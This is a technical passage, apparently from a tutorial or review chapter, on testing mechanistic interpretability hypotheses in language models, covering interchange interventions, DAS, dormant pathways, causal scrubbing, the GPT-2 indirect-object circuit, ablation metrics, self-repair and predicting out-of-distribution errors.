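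The researchers combined all three in one formula. If the mechanisms point to statements *p*, *l* and *r*, the score of statement *i* is

*Y*ᵢ = *w*(pos) · *N*(*i*; *p*, σ(*p*)²) + *w*(lex, *l*) · [*i* = *l*] + *w*(ref, *r*) · [*i* = *r*]

Here *N* is a bell curve centred on *p*, with a width σ that depends on the position. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights *w* are learned from data. No input belongs to just one mechanism, so the inputs don't need to be divided into groups.

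Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 swaps on Gemma-2-2B for each of the 8,000 combinations of *p*, *l* and *r*. They fitted the formula to 70% of the combinations and kept separate sets for validation and testing. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the formula scored 0.95. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than giving every statement the same probability, which scored 0.50. Because the formula predicts averages over the 150 swaps, this result can't show whether the model blends the mechanisms on every input or relies on different ones for different inputs.

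They also put filler such as "this is a known fact" between the statements. The pattern stayed much the same when the text became ten times longer. But with 10,000 tokens of filler, the model had almost no information about position in the first half of the list, except for the first statement. The mechanism that uses the name had also weakened. Weights fitted to short lists are therefore unreliable for long ones, and testing them on more short lists would not reveal the problem.

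## Checking whether a passed test means anything

A hypothesis can correctly predict the results of swaps and still be wrong about how the network normally works. The swap itself may create the effect, or the search for a variable may be flexible enough to fit almost anything. A high score is therefore evidence only if a false hypothesis would have scored lower.

### Dormant pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example of a tiny network that copies its input. For an input *x*, its three hidden units are (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, which equals *x*. The signal passes through *h*₃. *h*₁ has no effect on the output, and *h*₂ could affect it but is always 0.

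Suppose we swap the value along the direction (1, 1, 0), with *x* = 1 as the base and *x* = 5 as the source:

1. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for the base and (5, 0, 5) for the source, so they differ by (4, 0, 4).
2. The part of this difference that lies along (1, 1, 0) is (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding that part to the base gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

This is what we would expect if the direction carried *x*. But the output stays at 1 when we swap *h*₁ alone, *h*₂ alone, or both units together. The diagonal swap changes the output because it turns half of the inputs' difference in *h*₁ into a change in *h*₂, setting *h*₂ to 2 although it is 0 for every real input.

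Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model should complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom reached the park, Tom handed the ball to" with "Anna". Wang and colleagues had earlier found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads but seemed to contribute almost nothing. Distributed alignment search (DAS) nevertheless found a direction in the MLP's hidden activations that appeared to hold the position of the repeated name.

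The table shows how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured as a difference in logits, and how often it changed the answer. The swaps should make the model choose the wrong name, so a reduction of more than 100% is a success.

| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: the direction DAS found | 46.7% | 4.2% |
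| MLP: that direction without the part the output matrix ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: all hidden activations | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream: the direction DAS found | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: that direction without the part the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: the whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but only 768 outputs, so its output matrix maps at least 2,304 dimensions to zero, and changes in those dimensions can't affect anything later in the network. Yet most of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, and swapping all the MLP's activations made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks.

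The test sentences used different names, objects and templates from those in the search, but this did not expose the problem. The researchers could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They expect such directions in every MLP between two components where one passes a variable to the other. The residual stream is safer because everything earlier layers contribute at a token position has to pass through it.

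### Whether this is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these results illusions. They consider the results facts about how networks spread information over many units, and they argue that the check that removes the ignored part of a direction would also reject *h*₃, the unit that carries the signal in the tiny network. Changes along (0, −1, 2) do not affect the output, 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. Removing the part along (0, −1, 2) from *h*₃'s direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

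The drop to 1.8 depends on leaving the remainder at its shortened length. Rescaling it to full length, as the original code does, returns the output to 5, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the drop larger. The direction (1, 1, 0) also gives 5 with rescaling, and 2.6 without it, so neither version of the check identifies *h*₃ as the better direction. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in such a small network, where rotating the hidden layer would make (1, 1, 0) play the role of *h*₃. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with those of the residual stream.

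In their reply, Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments. When they repeated the search in GPT-2 small, IIA was 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, so anyone using IIA would have rejected the MLP direction. They also point out that the logit-based measure can show a 50% effect when the probability of the right name falls only from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had defended that measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three with effects this large could together change the answer.

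The original paper also includes an experiment on facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. The researchers fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. As the reply notes, this can support only the trivial hypothesis that the location holds the source's answer.

Both sides agree that GPT-2 small does not normally get the name's position from this MLP. A researcher who only wants to change the output can still use the direction, since it does change the logits. But the direction does not explain how the model completes ordinary sentences, whether or not we call it an illusion.

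### Alignment maps that fit anything

DAS restricts its alignment maps to rotations. Without any restriction, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, some map gives an IIA of 100% for any algorithm and any network, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are;
- different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer;
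- at every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps in order;
- the network and the algorithm both solve the task.

These conditions are easy to meet, at least approximately. If the activations always identify the input, a map can translate them into the values the algorithm's variables would have. After a swap, it can translate the new combination of values into activations that lead to the predicted answer. The map then performs the computation that the network was hypothesized to perform.

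The theorem shows that such a map exists, but a search might never find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore ran searches in which the map was an invertible neural network. They started with the pair-comparing task, where guessing gives about 50%. On a small network with random weights, their most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%.

They then tried the IOI task on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 to 410 million parameters. Their hypothesized algorithm had one variable, for whether the first or second name is repeated. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learn this task. But the maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size, and they also aligned the two small trained models with the algorithm, though less accurately. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, since the networks can't do the task.

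Linear maps were more informative. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A complex map scored almost 100% both before and throughout training, while a linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. However, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also learn part of the task.

Restricting the maps to rotations assumes that the network stores its variables in flat subspaces, and matching variables to individual neurons requires an even stronger assumption. Researchers have found variables for which neither assumption holds. A failed linear search, such as the one for the carried 1, could therefore mean either that the hypothesis is wrong or that the restriction is. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its simplicity, and they recommend deciding case by case.

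Testing on new inputs does provide some protection. In another IOI experiment, the test sentences used names that had not occurred in the search, and the IIA was low, apparently because the map had memorised how to handle particular names.

### Activations that no input produces

Swaps can also create combinations of activations that no real input produces. Suppose a network's activations always lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that swapping coordinates can take activations outside almost any shape other than a box aligned with the axes. They also measured such departures when adding difference-of-means vectors, when replacing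 activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and in the price-tagging experiment with Boundless DAS.

Some departures are harmless. If later layers ignore a dimension, an unusual value in it can't affect the output. The same is true if later layers use only the sign of a quantity and the swap changes only its size. However, whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim being tested, because a change that doesn't affect the output may still alter an intermediate layer that the claim is about.

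Other departures produce the expected output by an abnormal route. Grant and colleagues construct a network that assigns an input to class A if the total activity of three units is above zero, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two possible inputs. To turn B into A, we add the difference between the average A activations and the average B activations:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class |
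|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B input, after adding the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B input, after adding the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both interventions give the expected answer, but for the first B input, that answer depends entirely on unit 3, which is inactive for all four real inputs. Someone who looked only at the outputs would conclude that the difference vector reproduces what makes an input belong to class A.

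An abnormal route can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add to the network a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. After the intervention on the first B input, the network answers "A" when this number is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1 it answers "C", although no real input would produce that answer with a number that low. Tests in other contexts can reveal such effects, but nobody can test every context.

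Their remedy is to train the alignment map to produce more natural activations. The high-level model specifies which values the variables should have after each swap. The researchers find real inputs with those values, average their activations, and add a loss term that penalises the distance between this average and the swapped activations. In the price-tagging experiment, a small weight on this term made the activations more natural without reducing the IIA. In an artificial task with ten classes, a version of the term that applied only to the relevant subspaces worked even better. It cut a measure of how unnatural the activations were from 0.032 to 0.007, with an IIA above 99% in both cases. Subspaces found this way also worked better on classes left out of the search.

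The method reduces both harmless and harmful departures, and some abnormal routes may remain. The average of several natural activations may not be natural either. In the three-unit network, the average of the two A inputs activates none of the units, so the network would assign it to class B.

### Effects larger than the network's own

Swapping a single direction sometimes changes the output more than swapping the whole activation vector that contains it. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as a swap of the whole vector. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that most of the excess comes from the way DAS trains the direction, so the higher score doesn't by itself show that DAS has isolated the variable especially well.

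For small changes, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of a vector add up to the effect of swapping all of it. One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. Suppose the source differs from the base by Δ = (1, 0), and the output rises with the sum of the two coordinates, which we can write as *w* = (1, 1). Swapping along a direction *d* of length 1 changes the output by (*w* · *d*)(*d* · Δ):

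| What we swap | Change in output |
|---|---|
| The whole vector | 1 |
| The direction of the actual change, (1, 0) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between Δ and *w*, (0.92, 0.38) | 1.21 |
| The direction perpendicular to that, (−0.38, 0.92) | −0.21 |

The halfway direction has the largest effect because it moves the second coordinate by 0.35, even though the two inputs have the same second coordinate. If the output depended only on that coordinate, swapping the whole vector would change nothing, but swapping only along the halfway direction would still change the output by 0.5. This is the dormant pathway that Makelov and colleagues described.

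The usual loss in DAS, −log *p*, keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable, so training favours directions with exaggerated effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this exaggeration on 90 tasks and 14 models. They first tested the output of the last layer at the last token, where swapping the whole vector has exactly the same effect on the next token as replacing the entire input. DAS produced a larger effect than that in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, typically 1.6 to 3 times as large. When they changed only the loss, so that it penalised any difference from the effect of replacing the input, the typical result was within 3% of that effect.

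The excess also occurs deeper inside the network. In six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. For film reviews such as "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", swapping the whole vector at the verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5 0.5B had 9% of the effect of replacing the review, while swapping only the DAS direction there had 86%. A map of where DAS succeeds would therefore make this location look far more important than it normally is. Holding the later layers' attention patterns fixed removed 58% of the total excess, so many of these directions seem to work by changing what later positions attend to.

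Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can miss an excess effect because it only measures whether the answer changed. If swapping the whole vector already changes the answer, swapping along a direction with three times the effect gets the same score.

The comparison with the whole vector makes sense only when the swap should produce the source's own answer. In the example of adding three numbers, swapping the sum of the first two from (4, 4, 9) into (1, 2, 3) should give 11, while swapping the whole vector should give 17. To use the comparison for that kind of hypothesis, a researcher needs pairs of inputs that differ only in the variable of interest.

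### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested so many regions without correcting for their number that some were bound to pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on a BERT with random weights, which can't have learned anything about sentiment. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several principal components of its activations correlated with sentiment at the usual 5% significance threshold, and a probe could predict sentiment better than chance.

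Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations. The probe is harder to deal with, because even random layers pass on information about which words a text contains. A probe on a trained network should therefore be compared with the same probe on a random network, not with chance.

The paper recommends making such comparisons for every kind of explanation, including causal ones. Randomising all the weights tests whether the result depends on training at all, while randomising a single block tests whether it depends on what that block has learned. Shuffling the labels shows how well the method can fit a pattern that doesn't exist. Checking partly trained versions of the network shows whether the supposed mechanism appears when the ability does, as the linear maps did in Pythia.

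We can turn the results into a significance test by repeating the analysis on *B* randomised networks. If the real network scores higher than all of them, the *p*-value is 1/(*B* + 1). With 20 randomised networks, it is 1/21, or about 0.048. Creating these networks takes little compute, but a method such as DAS has to repeat its whole search on each one.

Even when a hypothesis passes this test, an incompatible one may have equally high IIA, because networks often contain several pathways that could each produce the same behaviour, including backup components that take over when others fail. The paper recommends reporting every explanation consistent with the evidence and looking for interventions for which those explanations predict different results.

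### Choosing controls

No single control covers all of these problems, but most are simple to run once the original test exists:

| Possible problem | What to run | What would count against the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| A dormant pathway | Swap the whole component, then swap the direction without the part that later layers ignore | Either swap has much less effect than the original |
| An overly flexible map | Repeat the search on an untrained network, and test the original map on names or objects it has not met | A high score on the untrained network, or a low one on the new inputs |
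| Unnatural activations | Compare swapped activations with real ones, check for units that only swaps activate, and vary the context | The answer depends on units that are normally silent, or changes with irrelevant context |
| An inflated effect | Use pairs that differ only in the variable, and compare the direction with the whole vector | The direction has an effect where the whole vector has none |
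| Success by chance | Repeat the analysis on about 20 randomised networks | Some of them score as high as the real one |

If a direction merely has a larger effect than the whole vector, the hypothesis may still be right about the location, but the size of the effect is not evidence for it. When swapping the whole vector seems to do nothing, Tanyel and Ayvaz also swap it together with each of the other parts of the sentence at the same layer, in case it matters only in combination. Even counting these joint swaps, DAS had a significant effect at 4,300 locations where the whole vector had none, although most of these effects were small.

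The scores in these comparisons also need margins of error. Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity first requires researchers to state which inputs and interventions a score is meant to cover. The earlier figure of 738 swaps for a margin of 5 percentage points holds only if researchers fix the number of swaps in advance. But they often watch the score during the test and stop when it looks good, which makes passing by luck more likely.

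To allow for this, Asiaee uses margins that hold at every point during the test simultaneously. After *n* swaps, the simplest version gives a margin of

√(log(2/δₙ) / 2*n*), where δₙ = 6δ/(π²*n*²)

and δ is the accepted risk of error, such as 0.05. After 738 swaps, this margin is about 11 points instead of 5, and getting it down to 5 takes about 4,200 swaps. A more elaborate version takes account of how much the results vary, and it needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps in Asiaee's experiments. Some apparent differences between methods in those experiments turned out to lack statistical support.

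The framework also lets researchers concentrate on likely failures without distorting the score. Suppose swaps with large sums make up 10% of the intended test, and we notice that they often fail. We can make them half of the remaining sample if we give each one a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each other swap a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If 60% of the large sums fail and 2% of the others do, the unweighted failure rate is 31%, but the weighted rate is 7.8%, the correct rate for the intended test. Part of the sample always has to come from the original distribution so that no weight becomes too large.

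These guarantees apply to the score, not its interpretation. If a direction has an IIA of 95% but works through a dormant pathway, testing more swaps will make us more certain of the 95% but won't reveal that the pathway is dormant.

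## Testing a hypothesis about which components do the work

The hypotheses so far were about variables, such as the sum of two numbers, and researchers had to find the activations that held them. A circuit hypothesis is instead that certain components of the network produce a behaviour. These components are usually attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to later ones, but they can also be MLPs or, in attribution graphs, features. If the hypothesis is right, the other components don't matter for the behaviour, so researchers usually test it by ablating the others and measuring how much of the behaviour remains.

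The result of ablating components depends on what replaces their outputs. Suppose a component outputs 4 on some inputs and 6 on others, and later layers rely on receiving about 5. Zero ablation sets the output to 0, which may disrupt the later layers even if the difference between 4 and 6 is irrelevant. Mean ablation sets it to 5, a value the component never produces. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another, randomly chosen input, so the value is always one the component produces but doesn't depend on the current input.

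### Causal scrubbing

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests whether the components inside it are enough to produce the behavior, but not what those components represent. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests both at once by making every replacement of activations that should preserve the behavior if the hypothesis is true.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and has to decide whether either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D combines the results. Component C also feeds into D, but C and the third number are supposed to be irrelevant. The test works like this:

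1. Pick a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is yes.
2. Work backwards from the output. If the hypothesis is true, D's activation could come from any input with the answer yes, so pick one at random, such as (8, 0, 4).
3. In (8, 0, 4), the first number passes its check and the second fails. For A, pick a random input whose first number passes, such as (4, 9, 1). For B, pick one whose second number fails, such as (7, 2, 5). For C, pick any input.
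4. A should depend only on the first number, so keep the 4 and take A's other two numbers from yet another random input. Do the same for B, keeping the 2.
5. Compute A, B and C from these inputs and D from their activations. Compare the network's output with the right answer for the reference input.
6. Repeat this for many reference inputs and average the results.

If the network still performs well, it seems to need only the information that is relevant under the hypothesis. However, a vague hypothesis passes easily. For example, the claim that every component and every part of the input matters permits no replacements, so it always scores 100%. The test also can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data.

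Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. They hypothesized that two heads check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, and that a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. When the hypothesis also specified how the first two heads get their information, it recovered 88% of the transformer's performance. When it specified this for the third head instead, it recovered 84%, and when it specified both, 72%. The score falls because a more detailed hypothesis allows more replacements, and each one can expose an error. The test of the most detailed version combined up to 51 inputs in a single run.

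Researchers also used the method to test a popular account of induction heads, which continue repeated text by predicting B after "A B … A". In this account, a head in one layer marks each token with the token before it. The induction head then finds the token marked "A", which is B, and copies it. In a model with two attention layers and no MLPs, this account recovered only 35% of the performance. The researchers raised this to 86% by letting the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, letting it use more information from the first layer, and treating three first-layer heads separately.

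It is hard to know whether 86% is good. One of the method's authors commented a few months later, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", because an explanation with that score might lack only minor details or might be too incomplete to be useful. The same author later recommended judging interpretability methods by whether they help with practical tasks. The test doesn't reject every explanation, though, since another researcher reported in the same discussion that the account of modular addition held up well under causal scrubbing.

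### The indirect-object circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model performs indirect object identification, the task on which Makelov and colleagues found their dormant pathway. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "After Mary and John reached the park, John handed the ball to". The model's logit for the right name (here "Mary") was higher than for the other name ("John") 99.3% of the time. The average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

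A simple algorithm can do this task by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. To find the heads that might carry it out, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a method they called path patching. It measures how much one head affects a chosen receiver, such as the final residual stream or a later head, without going through any other head:

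1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations.
2. Run the original again with every head fixed at its original output, except the head under test, which gets its output from the other version.
3. Let the MLPs recompute, and record what the receiver would now get.
4. Run the original once more, changing only the receiver to the recorded value. Let everything after it recompute, and measure the change in the logit difference.

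They found 26 heads, out of the model's 144, and sorted them into seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", look back to the first and signal a repeat |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Mark the token after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that mark to detect the repeat by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the last token and turn the name movers away from "John" (S is for subject) |
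| Name mover heads | 3 | Look at "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they look at |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over much of the copying if the name movers are removed |

Further experiments tested these roles. The S-inhibition heads, for example, signal both which name is repeated and where it first occurred. Reversing the name signal reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, while reversing the position signal reduced it to −0.99, making "John" the more likely answer.

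### Faithful, complete and minimal

One of Wang and colleagues' three criteria for the circuit was faithfulness, meaning that it performs the task as well as the whole model. When they replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with averages over sentences with three unrelated names, the logit difference fell by 0.46, to 87% of the whole model's. The MLPs kept running normally in this test. Removing all the MLPs after the first layer made the model unable to do the task, so the circuit's 26 heads can't be the whole cause of the behaviour.

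A faithful circuit can reproduce a network's output while leaving out a second mechanism that can do the same job. A circuit is complete if it still matches the model when the same heads are removed from both. This circuit matched when the researchers removed random heads or whole groups of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, almost the size of the original logit difference.

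The last criterion, minimality, requires every head to make a difference, at least once certain other heads are removed. All 26 did, although some changed the logit difference by only about 1%. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* later tested published circuits statistically and found two in which removing 20% of the connections had little effect.

A 13-head circuit without the backup and negative name movers came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit did. The effects of omitted heads can cancel out. Suppose the heads in a circuit raise the right answer's score by 8, some missing heads raise it by 2, and other missing heads lower it by 2. The circuit then appears to recover 100% of the effect, although it leaves out two mechanisms. Removing whole groups of heads showed that the 13-head circuit was less complete than the full one.

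### Scores that change with the ablation

The 87% figure also depends on how the researchers performed the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes. Resampling instead of averaging lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position. Ablating the connections between heads instead of the heads themselves raised the median score to well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the model did. That version best matches the original hypothesis, which is about connections at particular tokens. Across the variants, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

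Scores also varied widely between sentences. The middle half of the scores could span as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The average can therefore be near 100% even when the circuit behaves quite unlike the model on many sentences.

Even when the correct algorithm is known, the right circuit may depend on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer whose algorithm was known because other researchers had compiled it from a program. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. This connection seems necessary under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but unnecessary under resampling, which replaces the positions with identical ones.

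Both results are correct answers to different questions. For the indirect-object task, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if it should explain only which name the model chooses. Scores in other circuits can be extreme. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) describes circuits built from features for sentences with a temporary ambiguity. One circuit in Pythia-70m, a very small model, produced 3.48 times the full model's logit difference, while one in Gemma, a larger model, produced only 0.07 times its full model's difference.

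### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to copy the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this more closely in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In their version, removing the name movers reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backup heads at their original outputs reduced the logit difference by a further 0.57.

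Researchers call this self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in models trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it in several model families on ordinary text. They measured it by comparing how much a head directly adds to the correct token's logit with how much the logit falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and removing a helpful head sometimes improved the prediction.

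Some self-repair comes from normalization rather than from other components changing their outputs. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so this division magnifies what is left. Magnifying a logit of 10 by 2% adds 0.2, which can hide much of the loss from removing the head. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this effect accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

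In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, proposed an explanation for much of the rest. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. In each one, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They varied the signal in these neurons gradually, from its normal value (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite answer (λ = −1), and measured the contribution of later components. For most of them, it followed a straight line:

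contribution = *b* + γλ

A component with *b* = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 in the normal run, so it opposes the answer. When the signal is removed, it contributes +1. It follows the same rule in both cases, although these two values alone could suggest that it had switched roles to make up for the loss. Ahmad and colleagues call such components counterweights. Of 81 later components, 52 were counterweights and 16 passed the signal on (γ above 0). Lines fitted to three values of λ also predicted the contributions at values in between, with a typical error of 9% of the range. A backup that switched on only after serious damage would not produce a line like this.

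The same scale shows why the kind of ablation matters. If a neuron's value is 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false twin, the neutral value is 2. Setting the neuron to 0 on the true statement corresponds to λ = −2, which pushes the signal well past the value for "false" instead of removing it.

These experiments covered one task with a one-word answer. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach followed a line, and all seven were counterweights. The backup heads' contribution in Gong and colleagues' experiment is compatible with this, since a counterweight's contribution can be positive and grow as the main signal weakens.

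Something similar happens between whole layers even when nobody intervenes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added. Stronger contributions were followed by stronger corrections. GPT-2, the model on which researchers developed these methods, did not show this pattern, so the effects of removing a component may be even harder to interpret in newer models.

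A small drop after removal is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Measuring the component's direct effect also helps, as does repeating the removal with later components held at their original outputs. A circuit meant to explain how the model normally picks a name may not need to include backups, but anyone who wants to stop a behaviour by removing its circuit needs to include them.

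### Looking for backups in larger models

Backup heads are hard to find in an intact model because they may do very little there. Gong and colleagues remove the main heads first, then look for heads whose own removal now matters more than it did before. In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. On eight other models from six families, adding the heads it found improved induction circuits more than adding random heads did. Adding them beat adding each model's next strongest induction heads on only five of the eight. Across several mechanisms, the method's scores agreed only weakly with how much repair each head carried out.

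Some circuits may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuits that distinguish living from non-living things in GPT-2, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. Each circuit recovered at least 85% of the behaviour. The researchers then removed each circuit's connections and ran the same automated search on what remained. The best new circuit in any model recovered less than 0.05%. They note that the search could have missed a backup that is spread over many more connections or that only different data would reveal.

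### Sentences on which the algorithm should fail

The algorithm for the indirect-object task discards every repeated name, so it should fail if both names occur twice, as in "Mary and John reached the park. Mary was happy. John handed the ball to". Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23% of such sentences, up from 0.7%. Adding a third "John" instead of a second "Mary" caused no such increase. The algorithm therefore helped identify a real weakness, but it doesn't explain how the model still got most of these sentences right.

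*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that the circuit did better than the full model on sentences like these. This is a result of the test, which ablates the connections to the duplicate token heads from every word except the second "John", while the full model keeps them all. The heads in the circuit therefore can't detect that "Mary" is repeated too, and they discard only "John".

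Restoring 10 connections from the second "Mary" brought the circuit's behaviour close to the model's, and sentences with three "Marys" required 20. The circuit again used all the original heads, so the list of heads still applied to the new sentences, but the algorithm that Wang and colleagues had proposed for them did not.

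## Using the hypothesis to predict errors on unfamiliar inputs

If GPT-2 small follows the algorithm proposed for the indirect-object circuit, it should make more errors when both names occur twice, and it does. Researchers had not used such sentences to develop the algorithm, so this was a harder test than matching the model's behavior on the sentences they had used.

Several rules can give the same answers on familiar data and different ones elsewhere. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify sequences of brackets. Every training sequence either had properly nested brackets, such as (()), or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same two kinds.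 The researchers then tried sequences such as ))((, which have equal numbers but aren't nested. Some models rejected nearly all of these, and others accepted nearly all. A third group judged them by the first bracket alone. These models didn't use that shortcut on familiar sequences, where it would have misjudged half of those with unequal numbers.

A hypothesis about internal variables might predict errors better than one based only on outputs. If we know how a model normally gets an answer right, we can check whether it does the same thing on an unfamiliar input.

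### Five tasks and ten kinds of unfamiliar input

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this idea on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. They used five tasks for which earlier research suggested a high-level model, and changed the prompts for each task in two ways:

| Task | Hypothesised variable | Changes to the prompts |
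|---|---|---|
| Give the name that occurs only once in a sentence | Whether it is the first or second name | Chinese names; a story followed by a question |
| Say whether a price is within a range | Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | Another currency sign; typos |
| Name the country a city is in | The country | Labels in another language; misleading examples |
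| Answer multiple-choice exam questions (the MMLU benchmark) | The position of the chosen option | New labels for the options; a fifth option reading "The correct answer is A" |
| Pretend not to know which Harry Potter book a passage is from | Whether to refuse | Longer passages; a reworded request |

None of these changes alters the task, so a model with a systematic method should still succeed, but the researchers chose changes that caused errors. Accuracy on the names task fell from 98% to 71% when the prompt became a story. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the model correctly chose 4 on an algebra question with options labelled A to D, but chose 6 when the labels were Alpha, Bravo, Charlie and Delta.

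The aim was to score each of the model's answers by how likely it was to be right. Every test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The metric was AUC-ROC (also called AUROC), which is how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, so guessing gives 50%.

Huang and colleagues compared their methods with two older ones. The first, a confidence score, averages the log probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in its answer. The second, an ordinary probe, learns to tell right answers from wrong ones on familiar prompts, typically from the activations at the last token, whether or not the model uses the information in them.

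### Counterfactual simulation

The researchers' main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the hypothesised variable can account for the model's answer. For the cities task, it works like this:

1. Collect familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, and use distributed alignment search (DAS) to find the subspace for the country.
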